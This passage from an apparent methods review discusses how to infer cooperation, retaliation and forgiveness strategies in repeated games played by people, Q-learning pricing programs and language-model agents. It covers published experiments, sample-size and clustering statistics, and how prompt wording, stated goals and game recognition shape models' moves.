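Conditional rates describe a player's behaviour without naming a strategy. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2011) instead start with a list of strategies and estimate what share of players uses each one. They assume that players sometimes make mistakes. If a player makes the move that their strategy prescribes with probability β, the likelihood of that player's record is

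likelihood = sum over all strategies k of φₖ × β^(mₖ) × (1 − β)^(n − mₖ)

Here φₖ is the share of players who use strategy k, n is the number of moves in the record, and mₖ is the number of those moves that match strategy k. A computer then finds the shares and β that make the combined records of all players most likely.

Suppose an agent in the round-4 example cooperates in rounds 1 to 7 except round 5. Tit-for-tat with a threshold of 1 matches all seven moves, always cooperate matches six and grim trigger matches five. If these are the only strategies listed and are equally common, the chance that the agent plays tit-for-tat is 95% when β is 95%. It falls to 76% when β is 80%, because a player following always cooperate could more easily have defected once by mistake.

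The answer also depends on which strategies are on the list. Any strategy that produces the same seven moves fits as well as tit-for-tat, and if it isn't on the list, the researcher will attribute the moves to tit-for-tat. Rossetti and Hilbe make this criticism of methods that choose from a fixed set. In the human studies they review, most players in games with a random end seem to use tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection. More lenient strategies become popular when moves are sometimes carried out incorrectly. These experiments give little support to win-stay lose-shift, which does well in many evolutionary simulations. Under this rule, a player repeats a move that brought a good payoff (5 or 3 in the usual prisoner's dilemma) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0).

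Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, inferred strategies without starting from a list of candidates. They combined each of the four possible outcomes of a round with the player's next move, which gives eight codes. They then grouped players with similar records and fitted a model in which players could move between phases of behaviour. With fixed partners, they found players who resembled always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. The game lasted 100 rounds, and they concluded that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people still learning how to play. A player may therefore soon abandon a strategy inferred from ten rounds.

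### Planting a defection

The best-known experiment with a planted defection is a pricing study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In it, two simulated firms set prices with Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each firm's program keeps a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge, given both firms' last prices. It usually picks the price with the highest value, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the resulting profit. Keeping prices high counts as cooperation between the firms, even though customers pay more, and undercutting the rival counts as defection.

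The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues did not consider this sufficient evidence of collusion, because programs can also keep prices high if they fail to learn how profitable it would be to undercut. In an earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, programs restricted their output even when they had no memory of past moves and so could not have been punishing anyone. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs had settled on their prices, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and both prices gradually returned to their old level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

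Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, on average from 1.78 to about the competitive price of 1.47, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier pricing. They then switched off learning and ran further tests on the same programs:

- When they forced a program to raise its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already reported that price rises also set off price wars.
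- In 914 pairs, the programs ended up in the same pricing pattern from any starting prices. They would have returned to it after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence of forgiveness.
- When they matched programs from different pairs, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13%.
- The single price cut lowered the deviating firm's profit in 92% of pairs. But the best possible deviation, which can last longer than one period, raised it by 17.5% on average.

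The response to price rises is not decisive because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, a strategy can punish any departure from an agreed price, including a rise. The last result is stronger evidence against the original interpretation. If a firm can profit from a better deviation, its rival's response doesn't deter a firm that looks for the best one. The high prices may persist only because the programs never learned to try that deviation.

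Other researchers still defend or rely on the punishment interpretation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered an earlier criticism in *Algorithmic Collusion*, maintaining that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports the punishment pattern in every run that reached equilibrium, so averaging over different runs did not create it. But the pattern also appeared in about 20% of runs where the tested deviation was profitable, which supports the view that a punishment-like response need not deter anyone. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) bases a method of preventing collusion on the punishment interpretation. If the critics are right, removing the apparent punishment may not lower prices.

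Simple learned rules can produce behaviour that looks like retaliation. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful Q-learning programs in a simplified market played win-stay lose-shift, which repeats an action after a high payoff and switches after a low one. Suppose two such players are cooperating and an experimenter forces one to defect in round 4. That player earns a high payoff and defects again in round 5, while the exploited player switches to defection. Both then earn little, so both switch back to cooperation in round 6. This looks like one round of punishment followed by forgiveness, although each player has reacted only to its own last payoff.

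An experimenter can apply the same checks to a public goods game. If the scripted co-players normally contribute 10 of 20 tokens, one of them can switch to 20 in some games and to 0 in others. An agent that contributes less after both changes is reacting to change in general, not specifically to free riding. This check is impossible in a fully cooperative group where players can only contribute everything or nothing, because nobody can contribute more.

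In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, a 2023 model, play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that defected in the first round and then always cooperated. Each player earned 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 10 and the other player nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in the other nine. It cooperated throughout against a partner that never defected, so the first defection changed its behaviour.

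GPT-4 may have kept defecting to exploit a partner it predicted would keep cooperating, although Akata and colleagues describe it as unforgiving. Continuing to defect earned it 90 points, compared with 74 for tit-for-tat, and its partner's constant cooperation gave it no incentive to stop. In another version, when told in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. When told instead that players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again, which fits forgiveness better than exploitation. The experiment shows that one defection could change GPT-4's behaviour for the rest of the game, but not that GPT-4 defected to punish its partner.

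GPT-4's moves also fit both grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. A second script can tell these rules apart. The table uses the round-4 example, now with a single partner, and shows moves in rounds 5 to 7. It includes Forgiver, a strategy that defects only right after being exploited.

| Strategy | Partner defects in round 4 | Partner defects in rounds 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C | C C C |
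| Tit-for-tat | D C C | D D C |
| Grim trigger | D D D | D D D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D D D | D C C |
| Forgiver | D C C | D C C |

Neither script distinguishes all five strategies, but the two together do.

### Asking for the whole strategy

Researchers can also use the strategy method, asking players in advance what they would do in every situation, as Fischbacher and colleagues did with their contribution schedules. Human players' answers may be more consistent than their actual behaviour.

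In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described a two-player prisoner's dilemma to each model, using neutral labels for the moves. They asked each model 50 times for its first move and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes. All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they differed in their other moves.

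| Model | Cooperation after being exploited | Cooperation after exploiting the partner | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | Win-stay lose-shift, with some randomness |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | A forgiving version of tit-for-tat |

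Pal and colleagues then had the models play one another for ten rounds. When the prompt described a game of at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round, so five different strategies produced identical records. When the models knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round.

Claude's strategy, Forgiver, shows that retaliation doesn't always deter defection. It always defects after being exploited, but cooperates again after mutual defection. A partner who always defects therefore alternates between earning 5 and 1, an average of 3 per round, the same as for mutual cooperation. Because the higher payoff comes first, constant defection earns slightly more whenever the game might end. Forgiver still won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues ran between the models' strategies, probably because none of the others was a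 constant defector.

The models' answers depended on how much history the prompt included. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds, Claude defected if the partner had exploited it two rounds earlier, even if both had cooperated since. It was therefore less forgiving than its one-round strategy suggests. Calling GPT-4o a grim trigger player could also mislead, since a model shown only one past round can't respond to earlier betrayals as a true grim trigger player would.

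Some strategies also changed when the prompt gave a chance of the game ending after each round. Llama switched to grim trigger, while Claude kept to Forgiver even when that chance was 50%. Claude almost always defected, though, when it was also told to maximise its own points. The method identifies a model's strategy under a particular prompt, which may not be a lasting disposition. Collecting 50 answers per situation doesn't solve this problem, because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model's answers fairly predictable.

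### What written reasoning adds

Language models can explain their moves, and these explanations seem to reveal motives directly. Jung and colleagues give examples where Qwen calculates the expected payoff of a single round. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, so Qwen defects. This reasoning is mistaken in a repeated game because it treats p as fixed, when the partner may respond to Qwen's moves. A defection based on this calculation isn't retaliation, even if the partner has just defected.

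But the calculation can't explain all of Qwen's behaviour. It favours defection for every value of p, yet Qwen's cooperation drop of 0.93 means that Qwen cooperated at least 93% of the time after mutual cooperation. Either Qwen reasoned differently in those rounds, or it sometimes used the calculation to justify a move it would have made anyway.

In a follow-up experiment, Jung and colleagues added a sentence reminding the model that the best move for one round may not bring the highest total. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous and extortionate partners rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while its cooperation drop hardly changed (0.91). This is better evidence of short-sighted reasoning than the written examples alone. It also suggests that short-sightedness mainly reduced Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and had little effect on its retaliation.

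They also counted words such as "trust" and "betray" in the models' explanations. These counts are weak evidence of motives, because a model that writes "I will not defect" adds to the count for defection.

An agent's written reasoning is most useful for finding misunderstandings and suggesting what to test next. If an agent writes that it defected because player 3 had contributed nothing, the experimenter can rerun the game with player 3 contributing. If the agent defects just as often and gives a different reason, player 3's free riding probably wasn't the cause.

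## Few rounds and few groups

A repeated-game experiment can have too few rounds for players to settle on a strategy, too few defections for them to respond to, or too few independent groups for the result to apply beyond the people or agents who played. Adding more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. If ten groups of four cooperate fully for 100 rounds, the researcher has 4,000 moves but doesn't know how any of the players would treat a free rider.

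### Rounds

A ten-round game gives each player only nine chances to respond to an earlier round, too few to cover the 16 outcomes that four identifiable players can produce. People also need time to learn the game. Montero-Porras and colleagues had 92 people in Brussels play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner, and another 96 play with a new partner every round. Neither group knew how long the game would last. The researchers analysed the rounds in blocks of 25. With fixed partners, many people tried out different responses in the first block and followed a simpler pattern afterwards. One pair experimented for 25 rounds, defected for the next 50, and cooperated only in the last 25, so both players would have looked like defectors if the game had stopped at round 75.

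Montero-Porras and colleagues' estimate that the learning phase lasts 25 rounds is rough, because 25 is also the length of the blocks, and they mention other long experiments in which behaviour settled after 10 to 20 rounds. They also leave open how quickly larger groups settle. But even a learning phase of 15 rounds would be a problem for much of the literature, because four of the six earlier experiments whose lengths they list were no longer than that.

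Early rounds are still worth analysing. Two subgroups of cooperative players in the fixed-partner game differed mainly in the first 25 rounds, when one usually answered defection with defection and the other sometimes forgave it. Both then cooperated for the rest of the game, so their records were very similar. A researcher who discards early rounds as practice may therefore lose all the evidence of how players settled on their later behaviour, including any retaliation.

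The 25-round figure may not apply to LLM agents, because they don't have to get used to a screen and playing changes only the history they read, not the underlying model. In *The Memory Curse*, seven open models played games of up to 500 rounds while the researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 21% when it saw the last 80. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, and cooperation stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten.

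An agent in a ten-round game reads at most nine past rounds, so the game can't reveal effects that appear only with a longer history. A longer game may not reveal them either, because the agent may see only the most recent rounds. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), for example, a model plays 30 rounds but never sees more than the latest ten. For LLM agents, researchers should therefore report the number of visible rounds as well as the number played.

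*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested games of 10, 20 and 30 rounds, using a task where agents could help one another without losing anything themselves. The models ranked mostly the same at all three lengths. But OpenAI's o3 completed about 15 tasks in the shorter version and 80 in the longer one, a much larger increase than the extra rounds alone would explain. It apparently needed the early rounds to clear up misunderstandings with the other agents. A short game might therefore make such a model look unwilling to cooperate when it is only slow to coordinate.

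### Chances to respond

For a test of retaliation, an informative event is a round in which an agent has seen a defection and can respond to it. Suppose an agent has n such chances and never punishes. If its true punishment rate is p, the probability of seeing no punishment is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

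95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Chances without punishment | Upper bound on the punishment rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

An agent that ignores five defections might still punish defection almost half the time. If no one defects, its punishment rate could be anything up to 100%.

The formula assumes that the punishment rate is the same at every chance and that one response doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions are doubtful within a single game. An agent that let the first defection pass may let the others pass to be consistent, or because its earlier moves are in the history it reads. Five chances in one game may then provide little more evidence than one. Playing five separate games with the same agent, with one chance in each, comes closer to meeting the assumptions.

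Standard error bars are especially misleading here. The usual 95% interval for an observed rate p from n chances is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the agent never punishes, this interval has zero width, as though the researcher were certain of the rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the interval on simulated data and found it too narrow even with 100 observations, when it contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard correction for small samples, or a simple Bayesian interval. If an agent punishes in none of ten chances, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%. If it punishes in three of ten, the interval runs from 11% to 60%, so a researcher couldn't tell whether the agent punishes rarely or more than half the time.

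Comparing games with and without a planted defection takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the previous section's example defection rates of 60% and 15%, a researcher would need about 17 games of each kind, according to a standard formula. If the planted defection raised the rate only from 15% to 30%, the researcher would need about 120 of each kind. Each game contributes one move to this comparison, however many rounds it has.

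### Why the group is the unit

Players in a group respond to one another, so their moves are not independent evidence. One early defection can lead four tit-for-tat players to defect for the rest of the game, producing dozens of defections with one cause. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) describes this pattern in public goods games in 134 Honduran villages. Fixed groups of five played ten rounds, choosing privately and seeing the group's result only after each round. Some groups settled into high contributions and others into low ones.

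Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Incorporating Contact Network Structure in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2015) defines it as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. It is 0 if groups differ no more than chance would produce, and 1 if all the moves in a group are the same but groups differ. With m moves per group, the dependence inflates the variance of an average by the design effect:

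design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the total number of moves divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent moves that would be equally informative. Ten groups of four that play ten rounds make 400 moves, or 40 per group (m = 40). If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 20.5 and the effective sample size is about 20.

| ρ | 10 groups, 10 rounds | 10 groups, 100 rounds | 20 groups, 10 rounds |
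|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 98 | 163 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 39 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, however many rounds each group plays. At a ρ of 0.5, playing ten times as many rounds barely increases the effective sample size, while doubling the number of groups doubles it.

If half of the 400 moves are cooperative, a researcher who treats them as independent would report a cooperation rate of 50% plus or minus 5 percentage points. With an effective sample of 20, the margin is about 22 points, and it grows to about 26 after a correction for having only ten groups. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for model evaluations, notes that standard errors can more than triple when analysts account for repeated answers to the same question. In this example, they increase by a factor of 4.5.

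The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that any two moves in a group are equally correlated. Moves in neighbouring rounds are probably more alike than moves far apart. The formula also applies to averages such as a cooperation rate, and a comparison within groups can be much more precise. For example, all ten of Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups contributed more with punishment than without. If punishment made no difference, the chance of all ten groups changing in the same direction would be 1 in 512.

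Groups that swap members during a session aren't independent. If Ann plays with Bob in round 1 and Bob plays with Carol in round 2, Ann's first move can influence Carol through Bob. *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (2009) traces such chains among 240 players in reshuffled public goods groups. The independent unit in such a design is the whole session, so Fehr and Gächter's 72 strangers provided far fewer than 72 independent observations.

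One remedy is a clustered standard error, which adjusts for correlations within each group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how the adjustment grows with the correlation, from no adjustment when results within a group are uncorrelated to counting each group as a single observation when they are perfectly correlated. But Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals also perform badly on small data sets. With ten groups or fewer, it is safer to calculate one number per group, such as its cooperation rate after a defection, and compare those numbers.

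A permutation test compares the two conditions without assuming any particular distribution. The researcher lists every way of dividing the groups between the conditions, and the p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three groups per condition there are only 20 divisions, so the two-sided p-value is 10% even if every group in one condition cooperates more than every group in the other, and the test can't reach the usual 5% level. With four groups per condition, the p-value can fall to 2.9%.

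### Choosing the number of groups

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, gives a formula for the smallest true effect that a design has an 80% chance of detecting. It applies to matched comparisons, where each group yields one difference, such as its contributions with punishment minus its contributions without. In units of the standard deviation of those differences, the formula gives roughly these values:

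| Independent groups | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.3 |

If the effect of punishment varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, ten groups are enough to detect an average effect of about 20 points, but detecting an average effect of 10 points requires more than 30 groups.

No simple formula covers a game with planted defections, several rules of play and a random end. A simulation can handle all of these and doesn't take much programming:

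1. Write a program for an agent that retaliates as weakly as would still matter to you, for instance one that defects after a defection 30% of the time and otherwise 15% of the time.
2. Give each simulated group its own base rate of defection, and spread these rates until the groups differ as much as they do in a pilot.
3. Simulate the whole experiment with the planned number of groups and rounds, including the planted defections.
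4. Run the planned analysis on the simulated data and note whether it detects retaliation.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of successes is the design's power.
6. Do the same with agents that ignore defections. The analysis should now report retaliation in no more than about 5% of the simulations.
7. Change the number of groups and rounds, and choose the cheapest design that passes both checks with a power of at least 80%.

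Step 6 is easy to leave out, but it catches analyses that treat every move as independent. Such analyses seem to have excellent power because they also report retaliation when there is none.

Researchers with enough pilot data can resample it instead of writing artificial agents. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) does this with an earlier data set of 60 runs per model. The researchers drew random subsets of 5 to 60 runs, and separately of 10 to 80 rating trials within each run, and recorded how the standard error changed. They acknowledge a weakness in their use of this method, which is that the pilot used an older prompt and they did not test whether answers to the new one varied as much.

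### What repeated runs of one model measure

A new group of LLM agents is usually another run of the same model with the same prompt, whereas a new group of people consists of different individuals. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes such runs as draws from one model's distribution of outputs. The runs can be independent in that sense, but counting them as different participants exaggerates the sample size. A hundred runs show precisely how one model responds to one prompt but reveal little about other models or prompts.

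Repeated runs may not vary. One factor is the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers could not calculate effect sizes because a model gave the same answer every time, and it identifies temperature as one of the causes. If a hundred games at temperature zero are identical, they provide no more evidence than one. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a companion to Lin's review, warns against using the small variance in a model's answers to choose a sample size, because low variance makes a handful of runs look sufficient. It recommends counting independent units, such as different prompts or runs, instead of individual answers.

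Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, report a sample size of 2,099 for agents from four model families. In one of their games, a player chooses whether to work or shirk while a programmed employer tries to anticipate the choice. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned an average of 14.2 points per round, less than people did, with a p-value below 10⁻⁶³. When the prompt told the model to predict the employer's choice first, its average rose to 22.4. The p-value was correct for the first prompt but did not measure how much a different prompt could change the result. The second prompt was a deliberate aid to reasoning, though, so it was a larger change than a rewording.

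Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested five models on seven single-round tasks, including a public goods game, and reworded the tasks without changing the payoffs. For each task, they fitted a simple rule linking the payoffs to a model's choices under some wordings, then used it to predict the model's choices under another. The rule often predicted worse than one fitted directly to the new wording. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the others.

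A researcher who wants to generalise across wordings therefore has to test a sample of them. Suppose a model's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between wordings and 20 points between runs with the same wording. With a hundred runs of one wording, the estimated average across all wordings has a standard error of 15 points. Ten runs of each of ten wordings reduce it to 5 points with the same number of games. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of how models divide money, uses this ten-by-ten design.

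The same logic applies to models. If five models each play 100 games, the sample size for a claim about language models in general is five, and they are hardly a random sample if three come from one company. A new version of a model may also behave differently, so results from the old version need to be checked on the new one.

### The samples in published experiments

The table shows how many independent games some of the experiments ran for each condition, and how many moves those games produced.

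| Experiment | Independent games per condition | Moves per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Montero-Porras and colleagues, fixed partners | 46 | 9,200 |
| Huynh and colleagues, public goods game | 6 to 10 | 180 to 300 |
| Vallinder and Hughes, per model | 5 | 7,200 |
| Tewolde and colleagues, repeated games | 3 | 90 to 135 |
| *The Memory Curse* | 3 | Up to 4,500 |

A study can record many moves from only a few games. Among experiments on people, the one by Alsobay and colleagues is at the high end, with 836 games in two waves.

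Huynh and colleagues planned ten games for each combination of model, multiplier and language, but the averages they plot cover ten games for Mistral, eight for Claude and six for the GPT model. Three agents made a move in each round, so the last point on the GPT curve represents 18 moves. By then the agents in a group were mostly making the same move, so ρ was high and the 18 moves gave little more information than six independent moves would. The general fall in cooperation appears for all three models and is probably real, but smaller differences between the curves could easily be due to chance.

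Vallinder and Hughes plot all five runs for each model, so the uncertainty is visible. GPT-4o's resources declined in every run, which is reasonably good evidence of a downward trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in three of its five runs. The Wilson interval for its success rate is 23% to 88%, so it might usually succeed or usually fail. Its average curve lies between the successful and failed runs and doesn't resemble either group.

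They suggest that a society of agents needs a minimum level of generosity at the start. In the three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. The explanation is plausible, but with only five runs, the three successes would have the three highest values by chance one time in ten, even if early generosity were irrelevant. More runs would settle the question and would be cheap, since each run cost $10.21 with Claude and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

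*The Memory Curse* also finds large differences between runs when agents read long histories. With 80 visible rounds, Llama 4 Scout's cooperation in the public goods game averaged 46%, with a standard deviation that reached 24 percentage points. An early accident could send a game into lasting defection. Viewed alone, such a game looks very stable, and hundreds of further rounds only confirm which path it took.

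Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of mechanism, game and models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. They warn that results for individual combinations may not be statistically significant, and base their conclusions on aggregated data. Aggregating is sensible when the question is about an average and the individual results agree. In all four main games, agents scored 0.16 to 0.36 lower with changing partners than with fixed ones, on a scale from universal defection to full cooperation. Because the difference has the same sign in every game, the pooled comparison is fairly strong even though many of the individual ones are weak.

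But pooling also hides differences. The average score with fixed partners was 0.59, but none of the four games scored close to that. The reported margin of 0.14 matches the standard error across the four games. For a claim about social dilemmas in general, the tens of thousands of decisions therefore amount to a sample of four games, which weren't chosen at random. And for how two particular models treat each other in one game, there are still only three plays of that game to examine.

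### Scripted histories

With LLM agents, the experimenter can get more informative events by writing a history that contains a defection and asking the model for its next move, instead of waiting for a defection to happen. Suppose four players each defect by accident in 1% of rounds. In a ten-round game, a given player will cooperate and then see that exactly one of the others defected about 0.26 times on average. Collecting 30 such events for that player would take about 115 games, or 4,600 moves. With scripted histories, it takes 30 requests, each in a fresh conversation so that one answer can't influence the next. The experimenter can also test rare situations, such as three defections at once, as thoroughly as common ones.

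Programmed opponents are a compromise, because the agent still makes its own moves throughout the game. Sohail and colleagues used them for 120 to 150 rounds per agent. This produces many events, but they are not independent because they fall within the same game. Using the method with people raises another problem. Sohail and colleagues told their human participants that they were playing against another person, and the participants might have played differently if they had known the truth.

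A fully scripted history makes the test less realistic, because the agent reads moves under its own name that it never made, some of which may be out of character. A model that always cooperates may never reach a history in which it defected first, so its response there may not matter in practice. Models also tend to continue patterns in the text they are given, including patterns in the script. In *The Memory Curse*, cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced the real record with an invented cooperative one of the same length. An experimenter could therefore get very different retaliation rates from the same model by placing one defection in a friendly or a hostile history.

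A single answer also can't show what happens next, such as whether the agent forgives after two rounds or whether its retaliation brings the free rider back to cooperation. With a limited budget, it makes sense to first estimate the response to each situation using scripted histories that vary the earlier rounds and the wording, and then run perhaps 20 or 30 complete games. If agents respond to real defections at about the rate the scripts predict, the larger scripted sample becomes much more credible. If they don't, the complete games are the better evidence, even though there are fewer of them.

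## Wording, memory and recording errors with language models

So far, every move in a record has counted as a choice that the agent made. With a language model, this isn't always true. The model only produces text, and the experimenter's software prepares what it reads and turns its answer into a move. Suppose an agent is in round 5 of a prisoner's dilemma, just after a scripted defection. The round then runs as follows:

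1. A program writes the prompt, which contains the rules, usually a goal, the names of the moves and the history. It may also contain a persona, a short description of the character that the model should adopt.
2. The model generates an answer, often after some hidden reasoning, until it finishes or reaches a length limit.
3. A second program, the parser, searches the answer for a move.
4. If the parser finds no move, the software asks again or fills in a default.
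5. The software calculates the payoffs and adds the move to the history that both players read in round 6.

An error at any of these points can create false signs of retaliation or hide real retaliation. If a move is wrongly recorded as a defection, the partner reads that record in the next round and may retaliate, so the error can affect later play as well as the data.

### The stated goal

An agent's moves mean different things depending on the goal the experimenter gave it. The table shows this for a final round that the agent knows is final.

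| Instruction | What cooperating suggests | What paying to punish suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own points | A reasoning error, or a habit that the instruction didn't override | The same |
| Finish ahead of the other players | The same | Possibly good play, since one token that removes three narrows the gap by two |
| No goal | A default tendency to cooperate | A default tendency to punish |

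Telling the model to maximise its points tests whether it can reason about incentives. Without a stated goal, the model has to guess what the user wants, so the test measures its default behaviour. A developer should test an agent with the goal of getting the best possible price if customers will ask for that, but leave the goal out if they will only describe a task. Running both versions shows how much the instruction changes the model's behaviour. The effect can be large. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 almost always defected when they told it to maximise its own points.

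The goal a model is given can also change whom it considers a defector. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), models assigned reputations to people who had helped someone or refused to. When the researchers told the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards condemning anyone who refused to help, even when the person needing help had a bad reputation. Under such a rule, a player who refuses to help a known defector looks like a defector too. Assigning a bad reputation doesn't reduce the judge's own payoff, so these judgements are weaker evidence of what a model would punish than a game in which punishing does.

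*Exploit or conform?* (2026) found that when models learned what a community believed about cooperating, their stated beliefs moved towards the majority view but their actions moved away from it. When the researchers added a stated benefit for following norms, the trend in cooperation reversed.

Readers need more than a short summary of the agents' goal to interpret the result. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) used three instructions that all asked the model to maximise its final score, but one added that it should cooperate whenever possible, and another that it could consider misleading its opponent. A summary that mentioned only maximising the score would be true of all three and would leave out these differences.

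### The names of the moves

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four open models from 2024 played copies of themselves for 50 rounds. When the models answered without reasoning first, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of every run, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The smallest, Llama 3 8B, almost always defected.

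The models still cooperated constantly when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the name of the game and rescaled the payoffs, but not when the researchers replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels. The constant cooperation also depended on the models answering immediately. When Llama 3 70B could reason step by step first, it defected almost all the time.

The larger models' cooperation collapsed when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired them with Llama 3 8B, which defected. A researcher who saw only the original games might have concluded that the larger models cooperate unconditionally. The wording affected how they played when nobody defected, but they still responded to defection.

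*Exploit or conform?* used the neutral labels "action 1" and "action 2", but warns that even such labels are not entirely free of framing. For example, a model may prefer whichever option comes first. Swapping the labels and their order between games is therefore safer than relying on one neutral pair. The name of a sanction needs the same care, since contributions differed by up to 4.8 tokens across Teo's four names for the same penalty.

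### Recognising a famous game

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may recognise it and recall advice about it instead of working from the payoffs in the prompt. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested this by swapping the payoffs of the two moves, so that the move called "defect" became the cooperative one. Players did fairly well if they both chose it, and a player who chose it alone did worst.

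With the usual payoffs, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo, both from 2024, chose the cooperative move in at least 75% of first rounds under every description. The table shows how often they chose it after the swap, in 20 runs per condition.

| Description of the game | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, without | Mistral Nemo, with reasoning | Mistral Nemo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as an iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
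| Unnamed, but with prisoners and the usual names for the moves | 35% | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Losses of money, with moves X and Y | 100% | 70% | 75% | 90% |

When Ong named the game, both models kept choosing the move called "cooperate" even though Ong had swapped the payoffs. In their published reasoning, the models recommended tit-for-tat because it starts by cooperating. Without the name, GPT-4o still recognized the game from its description and misread some of the swapped payoffs. This is good evidence that these two models relied on recognizing the game, although Ong measured only the first round and newer models may read the payoffs more carefully.

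Ong suggests that reasoning might reinforce a model's assumptions, because in the unnamed version GPT-4o adapted in 7 of 20 runs with reasoning and 14 of 20 without it. In the version with X and Y, however, it adapted more often with reasoning. Perhaps reasoning amplifies the model's initial tendency, so that it helps when the wording directs attention to the payoffs and hurts when the wording recalls a textbook example.

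The same swap could also test retaliation. After several rounds with swapped payoffs, a scripted partner makes the move called "defect", which now benefits the agent. If the agent retaliates, it is responding to the move's name.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, offer more indirect evidence. They compared 120 pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version that its developer had trained further to give answers people approve of. The base models predicted human choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons on multi-round games, while the further-trained models did better in 57 of 71 on single-round games. Shapira and colleagues suggest two explanations for the single-round result, which the data don't separate. One is that such games are common in training data and further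 training may reinforce the textbook answer. The other is that people play closer to the textbook answer when there is no history to react to.

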